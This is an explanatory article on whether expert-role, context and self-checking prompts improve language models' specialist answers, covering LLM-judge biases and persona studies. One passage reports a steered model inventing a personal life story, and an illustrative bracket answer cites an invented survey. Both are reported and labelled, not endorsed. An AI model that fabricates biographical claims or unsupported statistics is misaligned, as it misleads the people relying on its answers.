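# Role-play, context and metacognitive prompts for expert work by language models

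## How prompts steer a model, and what counts as expert output

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and a prompt is the text a person gives it to start from. People who want specialist work from a model, such as an engineering calculation or a legal memo, often add three things to their question. They tell the model to be an expert, give it facts about the task, and tell it to plan and check its answer. These additions work in different ways, but because they usually appear in one block of text, it is easy to credit the whole block for a good answer. An addition that makes an answer read like an expert's does not necessarily make it correct.

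### How a model continues text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A prompt affects the answer only by changing those probabilities. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned.

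The weights get most of their content in pretraining, when developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Most of what the model can recall about aluminium alloys enters here, from both textbooks and student homework. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which worked with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, points out that the probabilities therefore describe how the many people who might have written the prompt would continue it. This idea is the basis for treating a role line as a way to select among writers. It also explains why an ambiguous prompt gets continuations that its author did not want. After an instruction to translate a French sentence into English, GPT-3 often produced another French sentence, because nothing in the text ruled that out.

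The solution was to put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, which left only one sensible continuation. On Curie, one of the GPT-3 models, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 18.7 to 33.3. A prompt that announced a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9. On the smaller Babbage model, the translator prompt did slightly better than the plain labels, 26.5 against 23.5. These results settle little about roles, but they show how much a prompt can improve translation scores just by making the task unmistakable.

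Instruction tuning has since removed most of this trouble. After pretraining, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, and usually on ratings of its own responses too, so that it answers a question instead of following it with another. This stage adds little knowledge of subjects such as metal fatigue, but it changes how the model uses the knowledge it has and sets the default tone, length and caution of its answers. A role line today therefore acts on a model that already answers as a competent assistant without one.

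Chat products also place a system prompt ahead of the user's message. This is a block of standing instructions, usually written by the product's developer and hidden from the user. The model receives it as more tokens, but special markers set it apart, and training teaches the model to give it priority when it conflicts with the user's text. Role lines often go in the system prompt but can also go in the user's message, and their placement varies between experiments.

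Chain of thought also matters for expert work. It consists of reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. A model that must instead give its verdict in the first token has only one pass through the network to work it out, which Reynolds and McDonell compared to taking away a person's scratch paper. If the verdict comes first, any reasoning that follows can only rationalise it.

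Users once had to ask for such steps, but a reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Developers typically train it on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that end correctly. Providers often hide the chain and let the user set how much effort the model spends on it. Because a reasoning model may already do some planning and checking, it is harder to test the effect of instructions to plan and check.

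### One question in three parts

Suppose an engineer asks, "Will this welded aluminium bracket survive ten million load cycles?" The danger is fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. A full prompt might add the following to the question.

| Ingredient | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a fatigue engineer. |
| Context | The alloy is 6082-T6. The weld class is FAT 28. The stress range at the weld is 20 MPa in every cycle. Use the fatigue recommendations of the International Institute of Welding. |
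| Metacognitive instructions | List your assumptions. Give your answer. Check it. State how confident you are. |

The stress range is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. FAT 28 means that designers may count on the joint for two million cycles at a stress range of 28 megapascals (MPa). Life varies with the inverse cube of the stress range, so at 20 MPa it is 2 million × (28 ÷ 20)³, or about 5.5 million cycles. That is well short of ten million, which would require the stress range to drop to about 16.4 MPa. The rule includes a safety margin and a particular bracket may last longer, but the engineer cannot count on that, so the answer is no.

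The role line is a persona prompt (also called a role prompt), which is text that tells a model who to be. It is also an expert persona because it names expertise relevant to the task. It contains no information about the bracket. Its effect is the difference between the model's answers with the line and those of the no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without the line. The two prompts can differ by only a few words. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a request about sepsis prediction whose two versions differ only in the words "as a data scientist".

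Context means the facts, definitions, documents or worked examples that the prompt supplies for the task. Someone could check each of the context lines above against a drawing or a standard. These lines also make the question answerable. Without the weld class and the stress range, the best possible reply is a conditional answer or a request for the missing information.

A metacognitive prompt instructs a model to plan, examine or rate its own answer in set stages. The term comes from psychology, where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. "Think step by step" is similar but does not qualify, because it calls for a chain of thought without setting stages or requiring the model to review what it wrote.

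Real prompts often mix roles, context and procedures. "You are an engineer who always checks units" is phrased as a role but includes a procedure, and if unit errors disappear, the procedure alone may be the reason. "You work under this design code" is also phrased as a role, but it gives context by telling the model which rules apply. Both can be fixed by keeping "You are an engineer" as the role and moving the unit check to the procedure and the design code to the context. Factorial tests, which run the ingredients in every combination, depend on this separation.

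Even careful role prompts tend to include more than a role. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 38 expert roles without chain-of-thought instructions or worked examples, which isolates the role better than most such prompts do. But they designed the roles to encourage professional terminology, so an answer that uses more of it is partly just following a style instruction.

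### Accuracy and expert-like output

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a known correct answer. Expert-like output has the depth, procedure and vocabulary of an expert's work, whether or not it is correct. Two invented answers to the bracket question show how much these two qualities can differ.

One answer reads: "No, you can't count on it." That is accurate, and no client would pay for it.

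The other answer reads: "6082-T6 has a fatigue strength of about 95 MPa at ten million cycles. Your stress range of 20 MPa is barely a fifth of that, so the bracket will reach its design life with a comfortable reserve. Inspect the weld toes every two million cycles. In a survey of 340 comparable brackets, 98% reached their target life." This sounds like a practising engineer, but it is wrong. It judges a welded joint by the strength of unwelded metal, so the comfortable reserve does not exist. The survey is an example of unsupported specificity, meaning a concrete detail with no basis in the prompt.

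*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A research pipeline gave the models precedent cases that human candidates did not have, but every model scored zero for legal provisions in the written part. The paper warns that such texts convey a "false sense of legal correctness" to readers who are not lawyers.

Ji and colleagues scored several qualities of expert-like output separately, including domain correctness, expert content depth (priorities, trade-offs and edge cases) and procedural fidelity (whether a plan or a piece of code is complete enough to use). Another score, non-fabrication, goes down when a response asserts statistics, citations or names without support. Nobody checked whether these details were true, so a low score shows only that they lacked support.

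### How researchers measure the two

The best way to measure accuracy is with a set of questions that have known answers. The bracket question could be included, preferably in a form that asks for the number of cycles, since random guessing would get a yes-or-no version right half the time. This scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but it assesses only the final answer.

Human raters can judge the rest, but experts disagree with each other more than one might expect. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked whether responses met listed criteria on 101 tasks. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts are also slow and expensive, so most studies of open-ended answers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

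A judge gets its own prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reuses one from an earlier benchmark. This prompt shows the judge a question with two answers and asks which is better, considering "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The judge therefore combines correctness and expert manner in a single verdict. A study can avoid this by asking for separate scores, as Xiao and colleagues did, or by having the judge tick off a checklist.

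In some settings, model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reached kappas of 0.60 and 0.61 with the experts, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the small Anthropic model that Xiao and colleagues used as their judge, reached only 0.54. *InsightPro* (2026) compared scores for 72 research ideas and found a correlation of 0.59 between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and human experts, against 0.57 between the experts. Soundness, the dimension closest to correctness, was the exception. Agreement was much worse on clinical questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges generally picked the same best model as the specialists but ranked the others differently. Ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with the specialists' at 0.467, while those from a panel of several models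 showed no agreement (−0.067).

### What sways an LLM judge

Length is the best-known influence. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of the same news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Once all summaries had to meet a fixed length, the figure fell to 57%.

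Newer judges do not all reward length, however. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant sentences and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, rewarded the padding, while all five of their 2026 judges penalised it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found mixed preferences: some judges leaned towards expanded answers, and one, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned slightly towards concise ones. Padding is a special case, since a longer answer with more facts may deserve to win. Still, readers of a comparison between a long persona answer and a short plain one need to know which model judged it.

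The effect of presentation is harder to correct. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

Confident wording can also bias model judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 conference papers in confident and hedged versions, intended to have the same scientific content, and had six models review them. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the ratio was 2.7 to 1, with ties on 72% of papers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 7 to 1, and in 21% of cases that model accepted only the confident version. Claude Sonnet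 4.6's scores also aligned best with those of human reviewers, so a judge that agrees well with people can still be biased.

Much of the effect came from hedges. Adding them to confident papers lowered the scores from all three models tested that way. Metacognitive prompts that ask for assumptions and doubts lead to answers with more hedges, so a model judge may mark those answers down for doing what the prompt asked. This result comes from papers, so the size of any penalty for bracket calculations is unknown.

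The wrong bracket answer above also has the advantage of including an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary plausible explanation, the judges rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often on average, though two of the six proprietary models rejected such answers more often.

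*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired sound research ideas in plain words with weak ones in persuasive words. Four open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) scored the sound idea higher only 55% of the time on average, with ties counting as failures. The judges differed widely. With no background literature in the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B got 94% of these pairs right and Llama-3.1-8B got 1%.

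The most telling check on findings about persona prompts is whether they hold under a different judge. Ji, Lee and colleagues rescored 200 pairs of answers, with and without a persona, using judges from three other model families. The persona's effects on expert depth and procedure kept the same direction under every judge, but its effect on domain correctness changed sign between judges. Judged scores are therefore reasonable evidence that a prompt makes output more expert-like, provided length is controlled for. Results on questions with known answers deserve far more weight in assessing whether a prompt makes answers more accurate.

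## Why an expert role might help

The argument for telling a model to be an expert predates most chat assistants. Its first proponents developed it using raw pretrained models, and parts of it don't apply well to the tuned models people use now.

### Where the idea came from

Reynolds and McDonell held that a prompt selects among possible writers. If so, a good prompt rules out the writers the user does not want. Simply describing the desired behaviour may not be enough. They warned that asking for thorough, simple explanations that point out the user's mistakes might produce a comic dialogue in which the helper calls everything wrong. They suggested setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student instead, because that familiar situation already implies the behaviour.

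Reynolds and McDonell's "Expert Generator" prompt applies the same idea to expertise in a short story with blanks for GPT-3 to fill. The narrator types a question into a machine that will simulate whoever is best qualified to answer it, "dead or alive, real or fictional". GPT-3 supplies the name that appears on the machine's screen, and the narrator puts the question to that person. The example question was how humanity should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want. The name on the screen was Elon Musk, and the narrator admits to having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. Reynolds and McDonell offered the prompt as an illustration and did not measure its accuracy. The example shows the risk that a model may pick the person whose name appears most often near a topic.

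*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) extends this picture to chat systems. It argues that a chat system built on a pretrained model plays the part its prompt describes, because staying in character is the most plausible way to continue a script. The model starts with a range of characters that fit the conversation, and the range narrows as the conversation continues.

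Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model's role-play to the game of 20 questions. Suppose a player asks the model to think of an object, questions it for a while and then gives up. If the player regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A role line is like an early clue in this game, since it eliminates some characters without picking one. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and they said it was unclear how that training would affect their account.

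Van Buren (2023), in *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, put teams of experts into the prompt. Van Buren had GPT-3.5 check a claim against web search results by writing a dialogue in which Sherlock Holmes and Watson debate the evidence. In another scenario, GPT-4 played the physicists Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether at a whiteboard, working from only the title of a recent paper on a double-slit experiment whose slits are separated in time instead of space. When asked about the topic directly, ChatGPT said the term was not standard and offered a vague guess, but the scenario produced pages of equations and working code for a plot.

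This is a vivid demonstration but a poor test of personas. The direct prompt was one short line, while the scenario explained what a double slit in time is and suggested the first step, and Van Buren gave further hints along the way. The simulated physicists also made an algebra error when squaring a complex wavefunction and corrected it only after Van Buren, writing as Noether, pointed it out. The final formula contains another mistake. Its interference term includes 2kx, which depends on position and should have cancelled, as it did in the corrected step. The dialogue then explains this dependence on position as if it were real physics.

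### The argument in four premises

The case for expert personas rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The training text includes good and bad authors.
2. The model's default answer is not its best.
3. A role line shifts the model toward expert authors.
4. Expert authors are more often right.

A prompt can select the good authors in uneven training text only if they have something in common, and a fatigue engineer and a tax lawyer are right about different things. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* by training small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Four simulated authors wrote equations with operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and the other two at most 20%. In the other, each author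 was reliable on different operators. The researchers looked for a signal inside the model that predicted whether its next answer would be true, and tested that signal on operators it had not been fitted to. The signal was harder to find in the second version, where the reliable authors did not form a group.

Real experts probably do form a group of this kind, because their writing shares habits such as stating units and citing standards. But those habits are easy to copy, which weakens the fourth premise.

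Early coding models gave the clearest evidence that a model's default answer can be worse than the best it can produce. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. Codex was able to write better code, since it did so when the prompt was clean. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that this gap grew with model size. A likely reason is that buggy code in the training text tends to be followed by more buggy code, and larger models imitate that pattern better.

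Developers have since tuned models to close such gaps, so a current assistant's default answer may already be near the best it can give. But tuning can leave a lot of room for improvement. Joshi and colleagues took Alpaca, a lightly tuned model from 2023, and trained it further on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. On other questions from the same set, which were factually unrelated to the training questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. The extra training could not have supplied those facts, so many of them must already have been in the model. On a second set of misconceptions, however, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Better tuning also leaves less room for improvement, and there is probably least in reasoning models, whose developers reward correct answers directly.

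The problem with the third premise, that a role line shifts the model toward expert authors, is that expert writing seldom opens by announcing the expert. The line "You are a fatigue engineer" is more likely to open a game or a training exercise than a handbook on metal fatigue, so a raw model could continue it in the style of a game or exercise. A label can still work if the model has learned in training what labels mean. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document in front of its text during pretraining. Afterwards, starting a prompt with wikipedia.org reduced harmful output, and starting it with factquizmaster.com improved results on common-knowledge tasks. The second address is invented, so the model must have responded to the words in it.

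Ordinary models do not get this systematic labelling, although instruction tuning may do something similar by teaching them to act on descriptions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is dealing with when the prompt gives little context.

The fourth premise is less certain than it sounds, because a model cannot check credentials. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in the field agree on, which makes the premise seem almost true by definition. But a role line can only select text that reads like an expert's, and that includes sales brochures and the speeches of fictional engineers. The wrong answer about the welded bracket, with its invented survey of 340 brackets, also reads like an expert's.

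A role also cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it plays a well-informed person, it will still name France as the champions, because a well-informed person would have done so after the 2018 tournament.

An expert role could help even though expert-sounding text is sometimes wrong, as long as it is right more often than other text. This is probably true in most fields, especially where a popular misconception competes with the professional answer. Roles are therefore most likely to help with questions of recall. There is less reason to expect them to help a model that tends to make mistakes in long calculations.

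### A mixture of authors

A simple formula shows how the premises work together. Suppose that each answer comes either from expert-like text or from everything else. Let w be the weight on expert-like text, a the accuracy of answers that come from it, and b the accuracy of the rest. Then:

P(correct) = w·a + (1 − w)·b

The first premise is that the text divides into two such groups. The second is that w starts below 1, the third is that a role line raises w, and the fourth is that a is greater than b. The gain from a role is the increase in w multiplied by the difference between a and b, so there is no gain if either the increase or the difference is zero.

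In an invented example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. A raw pretrained model might put a weight of only 0.2 on expert-like text, because most of the writing it learned from is not by experts. If a role line raises the weight to 0.7, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, from 48% to 68%. A tuned model might start at a weight of 0.95. If the same role line raises that to 0.98, accuracy rises by only 1.2 points, from 78% to 79.2%.

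No role can raise the tuned model's accuracy by much more than this 1.2-point gain. Even if w reached 1, accuracy would be only 80%. Going higher would require increasing a, which better information or more careful reasoning might do. A gain of 1.2 points is also hard to detect. On a test of 1,000 questions, it means 12 more correct answers, while chance alone typically moves a single score by about 13. A study may therefore find no effect even when a small one exists.

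The question itself also affects w. Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca's internal state, taken while it was still processing the question, to predict better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. They took this as a sign that the model infers what sort of author should answer. If so, a question that gives the alloy, the weld class and the stress range already reads like one engineer writing to another, and a role line adds less.

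In the formula, a role changes only w. But a role might also lead the model to act out an engineer, giving bold verdicts and telling stories from the field, which could lower a and make the answers worse.

### What researchers have found inside models

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations with and without a role, or change them and see how this affects the answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this for personas, and their results are relevant to the first three premises.

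The most informative evidence on tuned models comes from *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as evaluators and consultants. The models' default assistant was very close to the professional end, at a distance of less than 3% of the full range. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, "engineer" was one of the five roles most strongly associated with that end.

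This suggests that w is already high in tuned models, which counts against the second premise. The engineer role is already close to Gemma's default character on the axis. The evidence is indirect, because the axis measures what kind of character the model is playing, not how accurate the model is. The same study supports the first premise. Lu and colleagues fed the responses through the untuned version of Gemma and found nearly identical axes, so the differences between characters probably come from the pretraining text.

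They also pushed models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, away from the assistant end. When told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it. After the push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Playing the role more fully meant inventing a life story, but the researchers did not test whether the model's economics got better or worse.

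In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied how a role line changes a model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often name. The features that rose most concerned mathematics, teaching and problem solving when the role was a mathematics teacher, and quizzes, contestants and hosts when it was a quiz contestant. Some of this was unavoidable, because the averages included the words of the role line itself. But adding the features to runs without a role line also raised accuracy in 25 of 27 comparisons, though often by less than a percentage point. This supports a weak form of the third premise, because the role changed the topic and the setting, but nothing showed that it selected more reliable authors.

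A similar doubt applies to the results of Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*. For each of 29 roles, most of them professions, they compared a model's activations on requests that someone in that role might make with its activations on general requests. They then added the difference, called a role vector, to the model's activations as it answered multiple-choice questions. The mathematician's vector raised Qwen-7B's score on mathematics from 24% to about 30%. The electronics technician's vector raised it equally, and the geneticist's nearly as much.

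Those results do not look like mathematical expertise. The starting score was no better than guessing among four options, so the change might have come from something basic like handling the format. The researchers also picked the best directions using the same questions they used to report the gains, which inflates the results. Across seven models, only 16% of the directions that improved scores in the matching field made the model talk about that role's subject, according to a model the researchers used as a checker.

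*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) is the most direct test of author quality. Poonia and Jain gave small models prompts that differed in a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and copied activations from one run into the other to find which parts of the model carried the difference. Early layers built up a richer representation of the persona word, and middle attention layers used it to influence the answer. A word about quality can therefore affect whether an answer is right, as the third premise requires. However, the effect was tiny: the probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.0027 on average between positive and negative descriptions. The models had between 1 and 3 billion weights, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

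None of these studies tests the fourth premise, because activations cannot show whether the authors a model imitates were right.

### Forms of persona

"Give the model an expert role" can mean several things, and some forms include more than a role. The table shows how each might look for the bracket question.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | You are a fatigue engineer. |
| Retrieved role | A stored description of a structural engineer, which software picks to match the question |
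| Generated description | You are a fatigue engineer with long experience of welded aluminium. You know how weld class, stress range and number of cycles determine a joint's life. |
| Two-turn dialogue | A role line, then the model's reply accepting the role, then the question |
| Named audience | Write your answer for an engineer who must certify the bracket. |

A bare label is the easiest role to test cleanly because it adds little to the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, put "You are a" and one of 162 personas before each task and compared the answers with those given without a persona. Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, so they also tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" as a control. Expert labels did best in their own narrow fields, but they did not reliably improve on using no persona.

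Retrieving a role automatically saves the user from having to choose one. Xiao and colleagues converted each question and each of their 38 role descriptions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then selected the closest match. The match was sometimes a related profession instead of the right one. In a second version, another model chose the role from a shortlist, which gave slightly better overall scores than using the closest match. Neither version scored significantly better than using no role.

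The best-known example of using generated expert descriptions is *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They showed GPT-3.5 three requests, each with a description of an ideal expert to answer it, and had it write a description for a new request. GPT-3.5 then answered the new request with that description in the prompt. On 500 sampled requests, GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the plain answer better 23% of the time. Across all 52,000 requests, the expert answers averaged 138 words, compared with 108 for the plain answers. A fixed line telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field produced answers of almost the same length as the plain ones.

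Their own example suggests why the generated descriptions had more effect. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description mentions a physicist who understands protons, neutrons, electron shells, and electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer covers those forces, which the plain answer leaves out. The description is thus partly an outline that the model wrote for itself before answering. Even if this improved the answers, the role alone would not explain the improvement. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on accuracy instead and found an average improvement of 1%, small enough to be due to chance.

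*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an automated method similar to Van Buren's teams. The model invents several experts, answers as each of them, combines the answers, and then selects the best of the individual and combined versions. The repeated attempts and the selection step could each help even without roles.

Kong and colleagues introduced the two-turn dialogue in 2023. The user first sets the role, and the model replies in character. The experimenter samples several replies and keeps the best one. The question follows the role line and the chosen reply, so the model can continue from a sample of its own speech in that role. As in the 20 questions game, the reply is one more clue. Kong and colleagues reported gains on reasoning tests, but their method also involves choosing among replies, which simply naming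 a role does not.

A prompt can describe the reader instead of the writer. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of asking for a paragraph that a second-grade pupil can understand. This names no expert, but it still narrows the kind of writer the model imitates, because people write differently for children than for colleagues. For the bracket question, naming a certifying engineer as the reader might lead the model to state assumptions and safety margins that a general reader would not need. It also tells the model what the answer is for, which an expert label alone does not.

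## Whether expert personas raise accuracy

Several groups have compared expert roles with no persona on large sets of questions with known answers. None found a reliable gain in accuracy, though they disagree about whether expert roles reduce it. Some narrower experiments reported gains. Ji and colleagues looked at a separate harm, to how well open-ended answers follow instructions.

### 162 roles on factual questions

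*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test, revised in 2024 with newer models. Each prompt gave the model one of 162 roles, then asked one of 2,410 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. The questions covered 26 subjects, including law, medicine and electrical engineering. The roles included 112 occupations, and the other 50 were mostly relationships, such as mother or boss.

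Each role appeared in four wordings. Two gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and two gave it to the person the model was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The main comparison used six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

Zheng and colleagues then estimated each role's effect across all the models, adjusting for differences in the models' overall scores. Even the best of the 162 roles did not significantly improve accuracy over the question alone. Within single models, most roles made no significant difference, and others lowered accuracy. Larger models did not benefit more. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B version, while Qwen2.5 7B and 72B were insensitive to all 162.

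Roles from the question's own field scored slightly higher than roles from other fields, by 0.4 percentage points. But this compares one role with another, so it does not show that a matching expert beats no role. The same distinction appears in Luz de Araujo and Roth's 2024 ranking of personas by accuracy across seven models, including GPT-4. On law questions, the legal personas had an average rank of 4 out of more than 160, but using no persona ranked second. On health questions, using no persona ranked first, while the healthcare personas had an average rank of 58.6. The psychologist was an exception, ranking first on psychology questions, two places above no persona.

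One result from Zheng and colleagues looks more hopeful. When they scored each question using the answer from whichever role did best on it, accuracy was generally well above the baseline, so some role leads to the right answer on many questions that a model would otherwise miss.

This method uses the answer key to pick the best of 162 roles for each question, so the score would rise even if the roles were meaningless changes of wording. Suppose a model gets a four-option question wrong, and each role independently has a 5% chance of changing the answer to the right one. At least one of the 162 roles would then succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The true figure is lower because real roles are far from independent and mostly produce the same answers. A fair comparison would also give the baseline 162 differently worded attempts, which the study did not do.

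The gain would be useful only if someone could predict the right role in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried choosing the role closest in meaning to the question. They also trained one classifier to identify the question's field, then used the best role from that field, and trained another to predict the best role directly. Most of these methods were only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5 72B they were worse. The main problem is probably that the differences between roles on a single question are mostly noise, rather than a failure to recognise the subject, since the field classifier was right 78.1% of the time.

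### Three requirements for a persona

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that had used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, and some had no baseline without a persona. The researchers then set three requirements for how a persona should affect accuracy, each with its own metric. In the formulas, M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ means no persona.

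The first requirement is expertise advantage. An expert in the task's field should do at least as well as no persona, so this difference should not be negative:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

The second is robustness. Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should not change accuracy. The metric takes the worst result from a set I of irrelevant personas, and it should be zero:

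Rob(I, T) = the lowest Adv(p, T) of any persona p in I

The third is fidelity. Personas with more education, a closer match to the field or a narrower specialism should do better. The metric compares the expected ranking of the personas with the observed one:

Fid = τ(expected order, observed order)

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose that an expert in physics scores 60%, an expert in classical mechanics 63% and an expert in elastic collisions 62%. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

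Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these metrics to nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models wrote out their answers, and software extracted the final choice or number. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in engineering." Gemma 2 27B also generated broad, focused and niche expert personas for each question.

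Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving significantly on 37% of tasks with focused experts and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B with niche experts got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Expert personas tended to help, or at least do no harm, in history, but they tended to do harm or fail to help in physics and engineering.

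Averaged over all models and tasks, the focused and niche expert personas brought significant gains, but the fixed and broad ones did not. The personas that worked were the ones that revealed most about the question. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" indicates which principle is needed to solve the problem, so part of its effect may come from that hint.

Some of these personas probably contained instructions too. One task asks the model to answer from a passage that researchers have altered to contain false information. An example persona for this task, given to Gemma 2 27B before it wrote its own, describes an expert in applying information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for doing the task. Expert personas helped or did no harm on this task in every model, and such instructions may be part of the reason.

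Models were not robust to irrelevant persona details. The worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These results are partly due to chance, because the metric takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. But irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy significantly on average, which the choice of the worst case can't explain. Larger models were no more robust. A role line for the welded bracket should therefore leave out the engineer's name and hobbies.

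Relevant details had much smaller effects. Each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, each step closer to the task's field added 0.2, and each step up in specialisation added 0.8.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. They told the models to ignore irrelevant details, or had them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in the role. Both methods helped the models with 70 billion weights or more but made the smaller ones worse.

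### A study that found losses

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested six open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers had trained them on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The personas came in three lengths, from about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150 tokens listing qualifications and working habits.

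Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone, because the paper's full results list that model at 71.7% without a persona and the next best model at 68.4%.

Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks that an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and engineering questions and 0.40 for reasoning, and helped with writing and role-play. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

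Each category has only ten tasks, so one bad answer can move its score noticeably. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, for example, but the second figure has a margin of ±1.0. The gains may also reflect presentation. In one writing task, an email asking a supervisor for feedback rose from 7 to 9 when the persona version added a subject line and a list of points to comment on. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona adds no facts but steers the model towards a structure the judge expects.

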